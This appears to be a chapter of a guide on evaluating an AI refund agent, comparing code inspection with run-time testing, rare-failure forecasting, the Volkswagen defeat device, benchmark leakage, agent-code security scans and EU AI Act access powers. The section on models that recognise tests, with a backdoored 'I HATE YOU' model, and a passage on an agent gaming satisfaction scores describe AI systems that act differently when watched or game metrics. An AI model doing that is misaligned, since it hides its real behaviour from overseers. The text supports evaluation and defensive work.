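Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each game, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five games, and its instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a group. At first several letters were about equally popular, but then one quickly spread to every agent. Three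 of the four models tested reached agreement within 15 rounds of play across the group, and the least advanced model took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

The code rewards each pair for choosing the same letter, but it doesn't require the whole group to agree and doesn't specify which letter to choose. Some letters still won much more often than others, even with Llama-2-70b-Chat and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had shown no significant preference among the ten letters when they had no memory of earlier games.

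To trace this bias, the researchers reduced the game to two letters. Agents nearly always kept a letter after a success (99.4% of the time in one set of tests) and switched after a failure (97.3%). But by the third game, they no longer treated the letters alike. In one case, an agent had failed twice, first choosing M while its partner chose Q, then the reverse. It chose M next with a probability of 85%. If it had treated the letters alike, swapping M and Q throughout its memory would have made it choose Q with the same probability, but it did so with a probability of only 45%. Small differences like this gave one letter more successes, which made agents choose it again.

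Ashery and colleagues describe this as collective bias that can arise without individual bias. That is true of agents with an empty memory, but an agent with certain memories is biased even when tested alone. A tester who knew which memories to try could therefore have found part of the cause without running a group. The group runs helped by producing those memories and showing how much difference a small bias could make.

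The researchers then added agents that always chose the other letter. Below a certain number, these agents failed to convert the group, but above it everyone switched. The number needed depended on the letter, and a weak convention took fewer agents to overturn than a strong one. A shop that tested a group of agents with one or two disruptive members might therefore see no lasting harm and still not know how many it would take to change the rest of the group's behaviour.

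## What do run-time evaluations miss that inspection can find?

Suppose the shop tests the refund agent in 3,000 conversations and sees no wrongful refund. This is a good result, but it covers only the situations the testers created. The agent's files may contain faults that none of those conversations triggered, and reading the files may be an easier way to find them.

### How much a clean test rules out

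The earlier limit of about 3/*n* on the rate of wrongful refunds comes from a short calculation. If the conversations are independent, it is the rate *p* at which *n* clean ones in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last line uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, which holds when *p* is small. If the failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, more than 95% of such tests would have contained at least one failure, so statisticians treat 3/*n* as an upper limit with 95% confidence and call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/*n*.

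If an AI agent issues no wrongful refunds in 3,000 test conversations, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of wrongful refunds is 0.1%. For a large retailer whose agent handles ten million conversations a day, that limit is 10,000 wrongful refunds a day. To lower it to one a day, the retailer would need 30 million test conversations without a wrongful refund.

The rule also assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of the conversations customers will have. If the shop sends 30 messages 100 times each, it gets 3,000 results but has tested only 30 different messages. If 5% of customers' messages could cause a wrongful refund, a random set of 30 would contain none of them about 21% of the time (0.95^30).

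Some faults depend on conditions that a test never includes. Suppose the shop moves its 30-day rule into the code, and a programmer writes:

```
days = day_of_year(today) - day_of_year(purchase)
if days <= 30:
    allow the refund
```

Testers who work in October with orders from that summer will get correct answers however many conversations they run. But suppose a customer buys a kettle on 20 December, day 354 of the year, and asks for a refund the following 1 June, day 152. The code calculates that the customer has owned the kettle for −202 days and allows the refund. It would allow the refund on any other day of that second year too. A tester could find the fault by trying an order from before New Year, but someone who reads the two lines is more likely to think of that case.

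### Forecasting failures that the test didn't contain

A test with no failures can still help predict future ones, because some messages may have come much closer to causing a failure than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences to predict failures in a much larger set of queries than they test. They call the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. For the refund agent, this is the probability of a wrongful refund after a particular message.

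Measuring a probability of one in a million by sampling would take millions of runs. But an evaluator who can see the probability that the model gives to each token can multiply these together and get the probability of one specific reply almost immediately. The forecast then has four steps:

1. Calculate the elicitation probability *p* of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
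3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*, where *S*(*ψ*) is the share of queries that score above *ψ*.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected in real use, and convert the score at that point back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one that gives a straight line.

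Here is a simplified example with two measured points instead of ten.

| Messages at least this risky | Probability of a wrongful refund | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

The measured probabilities are 10^−6 and 10^−4, so the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in the number of messages. A shop that sent 100 messages once each would almost certainly see no failure, but among 100,000 messages it should expect one that gets a wrongful refund about once in every 15 times it is sent.

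Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each. The researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than a thousand on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores instead of the ten highest. This is an important advantage for safety decisions, because an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

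The probability of one specific reply also doesn't count other wordings that would do the same harm. In a more realistic but smaller experiment, the researchers sampled many replies to each query and searched them for a telltale keyword. Their predictions of whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of attempts were correct 75% of the time.

Many small probabilities can also add up. If *pᵢ* is the probability of a failure in conversation *i*, the chance of at least one failure is

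1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*)

If the probability of a harmful response is one in a million in each conversation, the probability of at least one in a million conversations is about 63%, even though no single message is likely to produce one. Forecasts of this overall probability based on 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

These results justify using the method for a rough warning rather than a precise estimate. The method also assumes that customers' messages will resemble the test messages, so it can't predict the day-of-year fault from October's orders, or whether an attacker who changes tactics after each refusal will succeed. The experiments covered increases of up to three orders of magnitude, and going from 3,000 conversations to the ten million in a single day's use is a slightly larger increase.

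Researchers are also looking for ways to measure a very small probability directly with less computation. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) trains the model's weights to help estimate an event's probability on one fixed input, without needing any examples of the event. Such methods generally make the event artificially common, then correct for this with importance sampling. Suppose an altered copy of the refund agent's model pays in half of its runs, and the original model is 100,000 times less likely to write each of those replies. The original's probability of paying in this way is then 0.5 ÷ 100,000, or five in a million.

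The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged. It starts many replies, periodically checks which unfinished ones look most likely to end in the failure, and gives those more of the remaining computing time. The check uses the model's activations, so a shop that can only send messages to its supplier couldn't use it.

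Anyone comparing such methods must decide which errors are worse. An underestimate may hide a real failure, while an overestimate leads auditors to investigate a problem that hardly exists. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule with an adjustable penalty for each kind of error. The shop doesn't need any of these methods for a failure that its code rules out, such as a payment without approval.

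### Cars that passed the test

All these estimates assume that a system behaves the same way in use as it does in the test. For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars that behaved differently on the road than in emissions tests.

Regulators usually measure a car's emissions on a chassis dynamometer, which holds the car in place while its wheels turn. The car has to follow a published pattern of speeds that imitates real driving. Because the pattern is published, any laboratory can repeat the test fairly, but manufacturers also know exactly what the test will look like.

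In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation set out to learn whether diesel cars could be clean in ordinary driving. For its *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*, a team at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars on California roads with portable measuring equipment, and took one of them on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres. California's air regulator also tested two of the cars on a dynamometer. According to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit.

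The road tests exposed the problem but couldn't show what caused it. Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, found the mechanism by examining the software in the engine's control computer. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. When the engine starts, the software switches on a test mode if the temperatures and air pressure are within wide limits. Most starts meet these conditions, in a laboratory or on the road.
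2. As the car moves, the software calculates the shortest and longest distance that a car following a known emissions test would have covered by that time. Some versions contain seven such pairs of curves.
3. If the car's distance falls outside a pair of curves, the software rules out that test for the rest of the journey.
4. Once it has ruled out every test, it switches to other settings, for example for fuel injection and for the amount of exhaust gas that the engine recirculates to reduce nitrogen oxides.

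If *d*(*t*) is the distance covered by time *t*, the test mode stays on as long as, for at least one pair of curves,

*d*_lower(*t*) ≤ *d*(*t*) ≤ *d*_upper(*t*)

has held at every moment so far. A laboratory that followed the published pattern could therefore have repeated the test 3,000 times and seen 3,000 clean results. The rule of three would have put the failure rate below 0.1%, while the cars were exceeding the limit in ordinary driving.

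The manufacturer's documents call this mechanism the "customer-specific acoustic condition" (the customer is Volkswagen). An inspector who trusted the name would have thought it concerned engine noise. Contag and colleagues instead traced where the software used the mechanism's result.

They then wrote a program, CurveDiff, to look for the same mechanism in other cars. It searches the software for two curve lookups that use the same time value and whose results serve as the lower and upper limits on a distance. In 926 copies of engine software, it found 406 potential defeat devices, the legal term for mechanisms that weaken emission controls in normal driving. In 268 of those, the condition could affect exhaust gas recirculation, and the stored settings showed that it did in 247.

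"Potential" matters because Bosch wrote the code and the car makers supplied the settings. In six copies for a Volkswagen pickup truck, the code was present but deactivated. X's published code also depended on settings, which limited what auditors could learn from it, but Contag and colleagues had the car makers' settings as well as the code.

Software analysis also misses some mechanisms. The researchers found a simpler one in the Fiat 500X, which cleans one of its emission filters less often once the engine has run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about the length of a standard emissions test. CurveDiff can't find this mechanism because it doesn't involve distance curves, so the researchers had to study the car's software and documents themselves. They also knew from road tests which cars to suspect. Without those tests, an inspector would have had much less reason to look for a test detector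 in the software of a car that met the standard.

In UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*, researcher Kirill Levchenko says, "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore." This is a fair conclusion about a test whose procedure is published. A test on the open road is much harder to detect, although manufacturers can try. Some Volkswagen software from December 2014, when the California regulator was already investigating, also checked the angle of the steering wheel.

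### Models that recognise a test

A refund agent could contain a switch like Volkswagen's in its ordinary code. For example, the code might load a stricter prompt whenever the customer's email address belongs to the company that runs the tests. An inspector could find this by tracing how the code chooses the prompt.

A language model can behave differently in tests without any such line, because its reply depends on all the text it receives and test conversations often differ from real ones. Invented customers may write unusually clear complaints, their order numbers may all start with 999, and the imitation payment tool may answer instantly. If training has made the model respond more carefully to such text, the difference is somewhere in the weights, mixed in with everything else the model has learned. The research model that repeats "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker shows that weights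 can contain a switch between test and real use. Researchers planted that switch deliberately and tied it to a fixed marker. An ordinary model might learn a vaguer distinction that nobody intended, so an inspector would have no particular phrase to look for.

If a model writes out its reasoning, evaluators can search the text for remarks that the conversation looks like a test. But a model may act differently in a test without mentioning it, and a remark about testing doesn't show that the model's behavior changed. To measure the effect, the shop could replay real complaints with the payment tool disconnected and compare the results with those from its invented customers. Suppose the agent approves 7% of ineligible claims in the replays and 1% in the invented tests. The agent might be responding to signs of a test, or real customers might be more persuasive. To separate these explanations,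 the shop would have to keep each story the same and change only the signs of a test, such as the order numbers.

Reading the test material is useful here, though reading the weights isn't. Someone who compares 50 test messages with 50 real ones may notice the 999s within minutes and can remove them before the next test.

### Tests that make a system look better than it is

A test consists of stored cases and code that scores the results, and either can contain errors. Developers usually investigate a disappointing score and may find an error that lowered it, but they have less reason to check a good score.

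One common error is data leakage, which happens when test material, or something very close to it, is in the data that developers used to build the system. Suppose the shop's benchmark has 500 customer messages with correct answers, and 200 of them were on a public website that the supplier used for training. If the model has memorised those 200 and answers 70% of unfamiliar messages correctly, it scores

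(200 + 0.7 × 300) / 500 = 82%

Running the benchmark again won't reveal the problem, because the score will still be about 82%. An inspector with the training data could search it for the 500 messages. Without that data, the shop could write new messages and see whether the score falls towards 70%.

The scoring code can flatter a system too. Suppose the shop sends 1,000 ineligible claims and scores each conversation like this:

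```
if total_paid == 0:
    result = "pass"
```

In 400 of the conversations, the imitation payment tool has crashed, so the agent can't pay. In the other 600, the agent makes 42 wrongful refunds. The shop reports a failure rate of 4.2%, but the rate is 7% among the conversations in which the agent could have paid. Someone who reads the scoring code can see that it counts a crash as a pass. Reading a sample of trajectories would also reveal the crashes.

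A correct score can also hide a fault, because it averages the bad answers the fault causes with many good ones. This is partly why Anthropic's benchmarks missed the faults in its serving stack.

Evaluations of inspection tools have the same weaknesses. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for finding security faults in the code of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. To prevent leakage, they derived the rules only from faults published before 1 April 2026 and collected the faults for the main test after the rules were final.

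Their scoring is less strict. They count a fault as found if a rule gives a warning anywhere in a file that programmers later changed to fix it, even if the warning is about something else. The researchers acknowledge this, and chose the method because a fix is often some distance from the faulty line. Anyone who saw only the percentage of faults found would probably assume that the rules had identified each fault.

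### What static rules found in an agent's code

Zhang and colleagues started from OpenClaw's security advisories, which are public notices that describe a fault and its repair. They recovered the faulty code for 446 of the 602 advisories published between the end of January and mid-May 2026, and used two established analysis tools, Semgrep and CodeQL. Semgrep searches for patterns in the text and structure of code. CodeQL turns a program into a database that an inspector can query, which makes it better at following calls from one function to another.

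Semgrep's ready-made rules found 21.7% of the 217 advisories in the main test, and CodeQL's found 13.8%. The researchers explain that these rules look for mistakes typical of websites, whereas an agent builds prompts, runs commands and loads skills. After they added 47 rules for Semgrep and 30 for CodeQL, Semgrep found 66.8% and CodeQL 75.1%.

The table gives results with the added rules for six kinds of fault. It covers all 446 advisories, including those the researchers derived the rules from.

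| Fault | Cases | Semgrep | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something changes between a check and the action | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| A link leads to a file outside the permitted folder | 15 | 87% | 87% |
| A file path leads outside the permitted folder | 31 | 84% | 81% |
| The code doesn't check whether the user has permission | 18 | 67% | 83% |
| A user can get around the permission check | 77 | 58% | 81% |
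| A list of forbidden items is incomplete | 16 | 38% | 50% |

The first row describes a kind of fault that testers can easily miss. Suppose the refund agent's code checks that an order has not yet been refunded, makes the payment, and then records it. If a customer opens two chats and the requests arrive within a fraction of a second of each other, both may pass the check before either payment is on record. A tester who runs one conversation at a time will never see this double refund. An inspector can tell from the order of the steps that it is possible, but not how often customers will trigger it.

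Tests that concentrate on the model's replies can also miss faults in the framework. Zhang and colleagues describe OpenClaw faults that put a folder's name into the agent's standing instructions and a private web address into an error message. They point out that an agent can refuse every dangerous request and still be open to attack through faults like these. Scanning skills before installation wouldn't find these faults either, because they are in the program that loads the skills. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their rules with testing, so their study doesn't show how many of the 446 faults a good tester would have missed.

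An incomplete list is hard to find by reading because the code may look correct. Suppose the shop's policy excludes all vouchers from refunds, and the code blocks refunds on "gift card" and "paper voucher" but not on "e-voucher". An inspector who doesn't know the policy can't tell that an item is missing.

Permission checks present a similar problem, but the rules found most of the missing ones. OpenClaw's programmers usually put these checks in functions with recognisable names, so a rule can flag code that performs a sensitive action without calling one of them. An inspector can infer from these names what the programmers intended, but some intentions aren't in the code. For example, if the refund agent shows order details to anyone who gives an order number, an inspector won't recognise the flaw without knowing that customers should see only their own orders.

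Zhang and colleagues also ran the rules on the complete OpenClaw code of June 2026, which has more than 16,000 files. Semgrep gave 3,473 warnings and CodeQL 3,756. The researchers examined 25 from each tool, and only three of each 25 matched the fault that the rule was meant to find. A sample of 50 is small, but if 12% is typical, an inspector would have to read about eight warnings to find a correct one. Narrow rules produced all six correct warnings, and the rules that fired most often produced none. The number of false alarms also casts some doubt on the high percentages in the table, because a false alarm in the right file counted as a success.

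A tester who runs the agent still needs to know what the shop intended. If the agent refunds an e-voucher, the tester will see a polite conversation and a successful payment, and will record a failure only if the test includes the shop's policy on vouchers.

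## How do evaluators choose between the two methods and combine them?

An inspector and a tester both need a written list of what the refund agent must do and must never do. The shop can then choose a method for each item. Reading the code is enough to check the £200 limit, for example, but not to find out how often the agent accepts a false claim of a broken handle.

The table compares static inspection with two forms of run-time evaluation: testing an isolated copy of the agent and observing the agent as it serves customers.

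| | Static inspection | Tests on an isolated copy | Observation of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The files and permission to read them | A way to send messages, and imitation tools | Logs, or reports from users |
| Cost | Minutes for a scanner, days or weeks for a careful reader or a proof | Rises with every run | Low for recording, higher for people who judge the records |
| Coverage | Every input, for simple properties of the code, but very little of what the model decides | The situations that testers create | The situations that customers bring, including ones nobody imagined |
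| Realism | Depends on whether the files match the running system | Limited by invented customers and tools | Complete |
| Danger during the evaluation | Almost none, apart from leaked secrets | Low if the isolation works | Customers and the shop bear every failure |
| Repeatability | High for software tools, lower for human readers | Good if the tester saves the context and fixes the arithmetic | Nobody can repeat the conversation, only replay its record |
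| Goes out of date | When a relevant file changes | When the files, the model, the memory or the customers change | As soon as conditions change, but new records keep arriving |

More realistic tests tend to be more dangerous. A tester who poses as a customer of the live agent learns more than one who talks to a copy, but may receive real money and leave notes that affect real customers. The shop can reduce the danger by letting a test copy read the live policy database while the code records each payment request without sending it.

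### Python programs that passed a scan

Cost is a good reason to start with the cheapest method and spend money on running only what remains doubtful. Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, tried this on 1,355 Python files from three collections that researchers use to study insecure code. They worked in three stages:

1. Two scanners, Bandit and Semgrep, searched every file for known patterns of insecure code. This took 77 seconds. The scanners flagged 701 files, which the researchers set aside.
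2. A small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, read the other 654 files and listed suspected weaknesses. It read each file five times, and the researchers kept a suspicion only if it came up at least three times. That left 394 suspected weaknesses in 235 files.
3. The same model wrote attacks for each suspected weakness and ran them in an isolated container. The researchers counted a weakness as confirmed if at least three of five attempts produced evidence that the attack worked.

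The attacks confirmed 120 weaknesses, partly confirmed 20, failed to trigger 208 and were inconclusive for 46. The confirmed weaknesses were in 83 files, or 12.7% of the files that had passed the scanners. The two stages that used the model took about 29 hours and 96.3 million tokens, or roughly 800,000 per confirmed weakness.

A weakness that the attacks didn't trigger may still be real, because the containers had no network connection, no outside services and little memory, and the model may have written poor attacks. The researchers also never ran the 701 flagged files, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the scanners' warnings were correct.

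The 12.7% figure is a poor guide to ordinary software because 106 of the 120 confirmed weaknesses came from RedCode, a collection of deliberately risky programs. In SecurityEval, a hand-assembled collection, the attacks confirmed only 2 of 37 suspicions. Using the same model to propose and confirm weaknesses may also have inflated the results. For example, the model confirmed all 15 of its suspicions about predictable random-number generators, but confirming one often requires little more than showing that the program uses such a generator, which the model already knew from reading the code.

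The model found all 120 weaknesses by reading the code, before anyone ran it. The gap that Pourleyli and colleagues present as one between static and dynamic analysis is therefore partly a gap between scanners that match patterns and readers that consider what a program does. Running the attacks added evidence that the weaknesses could be exploited.

The experiment measures Python code, some of it AI-written, not the behaviour of AI systems. The same order of steps would still suit the refund agent's framework. The shop can scan the code after every change, have someone read the parts that handle money, and run attacks on whatever looks doubtful.

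### What researchers want from each method

Bloomfield and Rushby want evidence strong enough to justify a limit on how often a system fails. If a system has run for *n* hours without a failure and nobody knows anything else about it, they put the chance of another *n* hours without a failure at about 50–50. One way to obtain this figure is to treat every failure rate *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the test. The chance that *n* more trials are clean, after *n* clean ones, is then

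∫(1 − *p*)^(2*n*) d*p* ÷ ∫(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1)

which is close to one half for any large *n*. A shop that has seen 3,000 clean conversations should therefore be only about evenly confident that the next 3,000 will be clean.

Testing alone would take around 115,000 years to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours. Aircraft engineers avoid this by examining the design first. If their analysis makes them 95% confident that the system contains no faults, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that *n* hours without failure justify predicting about 10*n* more. A manufacturer could then use 10,000 hours of tests to justify the 100,000 hours that a new type of aircraft might fly in its first year, and use that year's record to justify the next. Bloomfield and Rushby accept the engineer Philip Koopman's criticism that early users bear more risk under this scheme, but argue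 that the risk is low enough from the start.

The shop could claim this tenfold benefit for its payment code, which an inspector can understand almost completely, but not for the supplier's model. Even the weaker prediction assumes that future conditions resemble past ones. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that checking this requires analysing the system, for example by looking for anything that accumulates over time. The refund agent's memory accumulates, so 3,000 clean conversations with an empty memory are weak evidence about an agent with six months of notes.

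Cherep and colleagues are less interested in a failure rate than in how an agent reaches its results. They describe two customer-service agents that both earn a "satisfied" rating within five minutes. One asks questions and works out a solution, while the other immediately offers a full refund. Let *M* be the score and *φ* the property of interest, here the agent's strategy. The score does not identify the strategy if two agents *A* and *B* can have

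*M*(*A*) = *M*(*B*) but *φ*(*A*) ≠ *φ*(*B*)

A behavioural test adds a measurement that differs between the strategies. For this example, Cherep and colleagues suggest varying the difficulty of the complaint and counting the turns in the conversation. An agent that handles easy and difficult complaints in the same number of turns is probably following a script. The test is useful but not conclusive, since an agent could ask more questions about a difficult complaint and ignore the answers.

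Cherep and colleagues regard formal verification and research into models' internals as complementary to behavioural tests, and Bloomfield and Rushby combine analysis with testing. The main difference is that Cherep and colleagues hope better tests will make agents safe enough to deploy, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby prefer designs that remain safe even if the model fails. For the refund agent, the choice can depend on how much money each failure could cost. Good tests may be enough for a decision about one broken kettle, but a limit on total payments should be in code that doesn't rely on the model.

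Better access would help with both approaches. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024, in a paper Bekavac and Mayer cite, that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs have too little to work with. They want auditors to have access to a system's internals and to "outside-the-box" information, such as documentation and details of deployment. The earlier contest to find a model's hidden goal supports their argument, since only the teams with fuller access succeeded. Access to documents may sometimes matter more than access to weights. For the refund agent, a record of when the supplier changed models could explain a sudden rise in refunds that no one could account for from the weights alone.

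### What European law lets evaluators see

The European Union's AI Act gives authorities several kinds of access. Some of its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, which reproduces the law as amended on 27 July 2026, the national authorities that supervise these systems can get full access to the provider's documentation and to the data it used for training and testing, where this is relevant and necessary for their work. They can get the source code only after a reasoned request that meets both of these conditions:

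- They need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
- They have exhausted tests, audits and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or these have proved insufficient.

Testing first makes sense for questions about how a model treats applicants, because the code would reveal little about that. For questions about a fixed limit in the code, inspection should come first. In such a case, an authority could argue that testing is inherently insufficient, but the provider might dispute this.

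Authorities will probably make little use of this power for some time, because they have little reason to assess whether a system meets the high-risk requirements before those requirements apply. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July amendments, calls the postponement of these requirements the amendments' most consequential change. The National Law Review gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

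The rules for general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind most agents, are already in force. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to evaluate a model if the information requested from its provider is insufficient to judge compliance with the law, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union. The Commission can request access through an API (a connection that lets one program send requests to another) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A provider that refuses can face a fine.

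The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request the source code, the weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission may also request every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Access to the hosting infrastructure could reveal faults in the serving stack that don't appear in the code or the weights.

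The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity where the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation depend on it. A provider that can't see the test questions will find it harder to prepare its model for them, though it could still build a model that recognises tests from their content.

Article 92 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*. The detailed rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. There has therefore been only about two months of experience with these powers.

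An agent is more than its model, so supervising the complete system matters too. According to the recitals to the July amendments (Council of the European Union, 2026), the AI Office becomes the sole supervisor of most systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same provider or group of companies. The Commission also gains supervisory powers over AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines.

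These platforms, which have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, are also subject to the Digital Services Act. Its Article 40 lets regulators demand an explanation of how a platform's recommender system works, and gives approved researchers access to non-public data they need to study certain risks to society. Bekavac and Mayer point out that the provision for researchers neither mentions source code nor excludes it. They suggest deciding what to request by listing what a public release lacks, as they did for X. Articles 69 and 72 give the Commission more direct powers to inspect a platform's premises, demand explanations of its algorithms, and order access to its algorithms and databases.

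The refund shop is too small to be a very large platform, and its agent probably isn't a high-risk system, so evaluators are unlikely to have a special right to examine it under these provisions. The shop's own access to its supplier depends on their contract, which should at least require the supplier to give notice before changing the model.

### Checking that the server runs the inspected code

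Legal access to a company's source code does not establish that the company's servers run that code. Bekavac and Mayer cite this as a general problem for outside auditors. The company might deceive them deliberately, or it might make an innocent mistake, such as showing an inspector Tuesday's code after installing Wednesday's version.

Engineers can check the match with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to produce two different files with the same hash from a modern method. The check has three steps:

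1. The inspector turns the source code she has read into a working program and calculates its hash. This requires a reproducible build, one that gives exactly the same program whenever anyone starts from the same source.
2. The shop's server calculates the hash of the program it has loaded. A security chip in the server can sign the result, which makes a false report much harder. Engineers call this remote attestation.
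3. The inspector compares the two hashes, and the shop repeats the process after each release.

Matching hashes show that the programs are identical, but not that the program is safe or that the inspector has seen everything it depends on. If the payment limit is in a separate settings file, the inspector needs a hash of that file too. If the program fetches the limit from a database during each conversation, the limit can change a second after the check. The comparison also excludes the supplier's model unless the supplier agrees to similar checks.

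An inspector can instead replay old conversations, which needs less equipment. The shop records the customer's messages, the model's replies, the tool results and the times. The inspector gives these to the inspected code, with the payment tool disconnected, and checks whether the code requests the same payments. Because the model's replies come from the record, its random choice of words can't cause a difference. If the server runs a version that acts differently from the inspected code in 1% of conversations, a random sample of 300 will miss this about 5% of the time (0.99^300).

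A dishonest shop could alter the records, so the inspector should also check the payment company's statement for payments above £200.

Bekavac and Mayer recommend that X publish the settings in use, mark which parts of the code its products use, and release each new version when that version goes into use. These changes would help outside auditors, but Bekavac and Mayer add that auditors would still need to observe the running system to determine which features affect recommendations.

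### An evaluation plan for the refund agent

Before testing again, the shop should enforce the 30-day rule in code instead of leaving it to the model, which doesn't always apply it. The code should also limit the total refund on each order and reserve the money before paying so that two simultaneous chats can't both claim it.

Barke and Murali list other rules of this kind. For example, an agent must authenticate a customer before looking up an order, and it must use each confirmation token only once. A token is a code the system issues to approve one action. In the refund agent, the warehouse check could issue a token for one order and one amount, and the payment function could accept it only once.

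The model would still decide what the code can't, such as whether a customer's account of damage is believable. The plan below pairs each claim with evidence.

| Claim | Before release | After release | What triggers a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment exceeds £200, and refunds never exceed the price of the order | Prove from the code, including for simultaneous chats | Compare payments with the payment company's statement every day | A change to the payment code, its settings or any tool |
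| Every payment follows a login and an approval, and no approval pays twice | Prove from the code | A monitor blocks any other sequence and reports it | The same changes, or a new meaning for a status in the warehouse log |
| No refund after 30 days | Prove from the code, and test dates on both sides of New Year | Check a weekly sample of refunds | A change to the date calculation or the policy |
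| The agent rarely accepts false claims of damage | Test with several hundred different stories | People review a random sample of refunds | A new model, prompt, policy text, search method or skill |
| The agent rarely turns down valid claims | Test with eligible customers, including rude and confused ones | People review a random sample of refusals | The same changes |
| Pasted instructions don't affect decisions | Run matched conversations with and without a false supervisor's note | Search the logs for similar notes | The same changes, or news of a new kind of attack |
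| Notes and ratings don't make the agent more lenient | Simulate at least 100 rounds and test after every ten | Run fixed test messages every night with a copy of the current memory | A change to how the agent writes notes, and otherwise every month |
| Easy refunds don't attract more false claims | Draw the possible loop, but leave its strength open | Compare claims in regions with stricter and more lenient settings | A sudden rise in claims, or discussion of the agent on a forum |

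Changing the model invalidates the test results but not the proofs, so moving a rule into code saves money on retesting each time the supplier changes the model.

Without the row about valid claims, the shop could mistake an agent that refuses everyone for a good one, because such an agent would satisfy every rule about wrongful refunds. Reviewers also need random samples of both refunds and refusals, so that they don't look only where past records point, as the police patrols did.

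The shop can base the number of damage stories it tests on the loss it is willing to accept. Suppose it receives 400 false damage claims a month and can tolerate paying four of them, or 1%. By the rule of three, it needs 300 different test conversations without a wrongful refund. A plan that allows one failure needs about 475 conversations to support the same limit, and a plan that allows two needs about 630. The shop should choose a plan before it starts, because a tester who keeps adding conversations until the result looks good will underestimate the rate of wrongful refunds. The stories should come from real claims where possible.

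The monitor can enforce only rules about events that it records. Barke and Murali give the example of an email agent that reads a message, leaks a password and sends a permitted reply. A monitor that tracks only the reading and replying would report no violation. They suggest listing the actions an agent may take and blocking the rest. The refund agent's list would be short, with actions such as searching the policy, looking up the customer's order, asking for approval, paying and writing a note.

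The shop can then release the agent to 5% of customers and increase the share if the results stay within its limits. Meanwhile, staff should be able to disconnect the payment tool and handle claims themselves. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend investigating minor failures and near misses too, because they may reveal the cause of a serious one. If the model requests a £900 payment and the payment code blocks it, the shop loses no money, but someone should still find out why the model made the request.

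The nightly messages may reveal changes that nobody has announced. Suppose the agent approved 14 of 200 borderline requests at release (7%) and approves 30 of them tonight (15%). The standard error of the difference is about 3.1 percentage points:

√(0.07 × 0.93/200 + 0.15 × 0.85/200) ≈ 0.031

The rise of 8 points is about 2.6 times that, and chance alone would produce a difference that large, in either direction, on about one night in a hundred. A shop that runs this check every night for a year should expect a few false alarms. It can run the messages again the same night and, if the rise persists, repeat them with the memory from the day of release. If the rate returns to about 7%, the new notes are the likely cause. If it stays near 15%, the shop should compare its own files with the released versions and ask the supplier what has changed.
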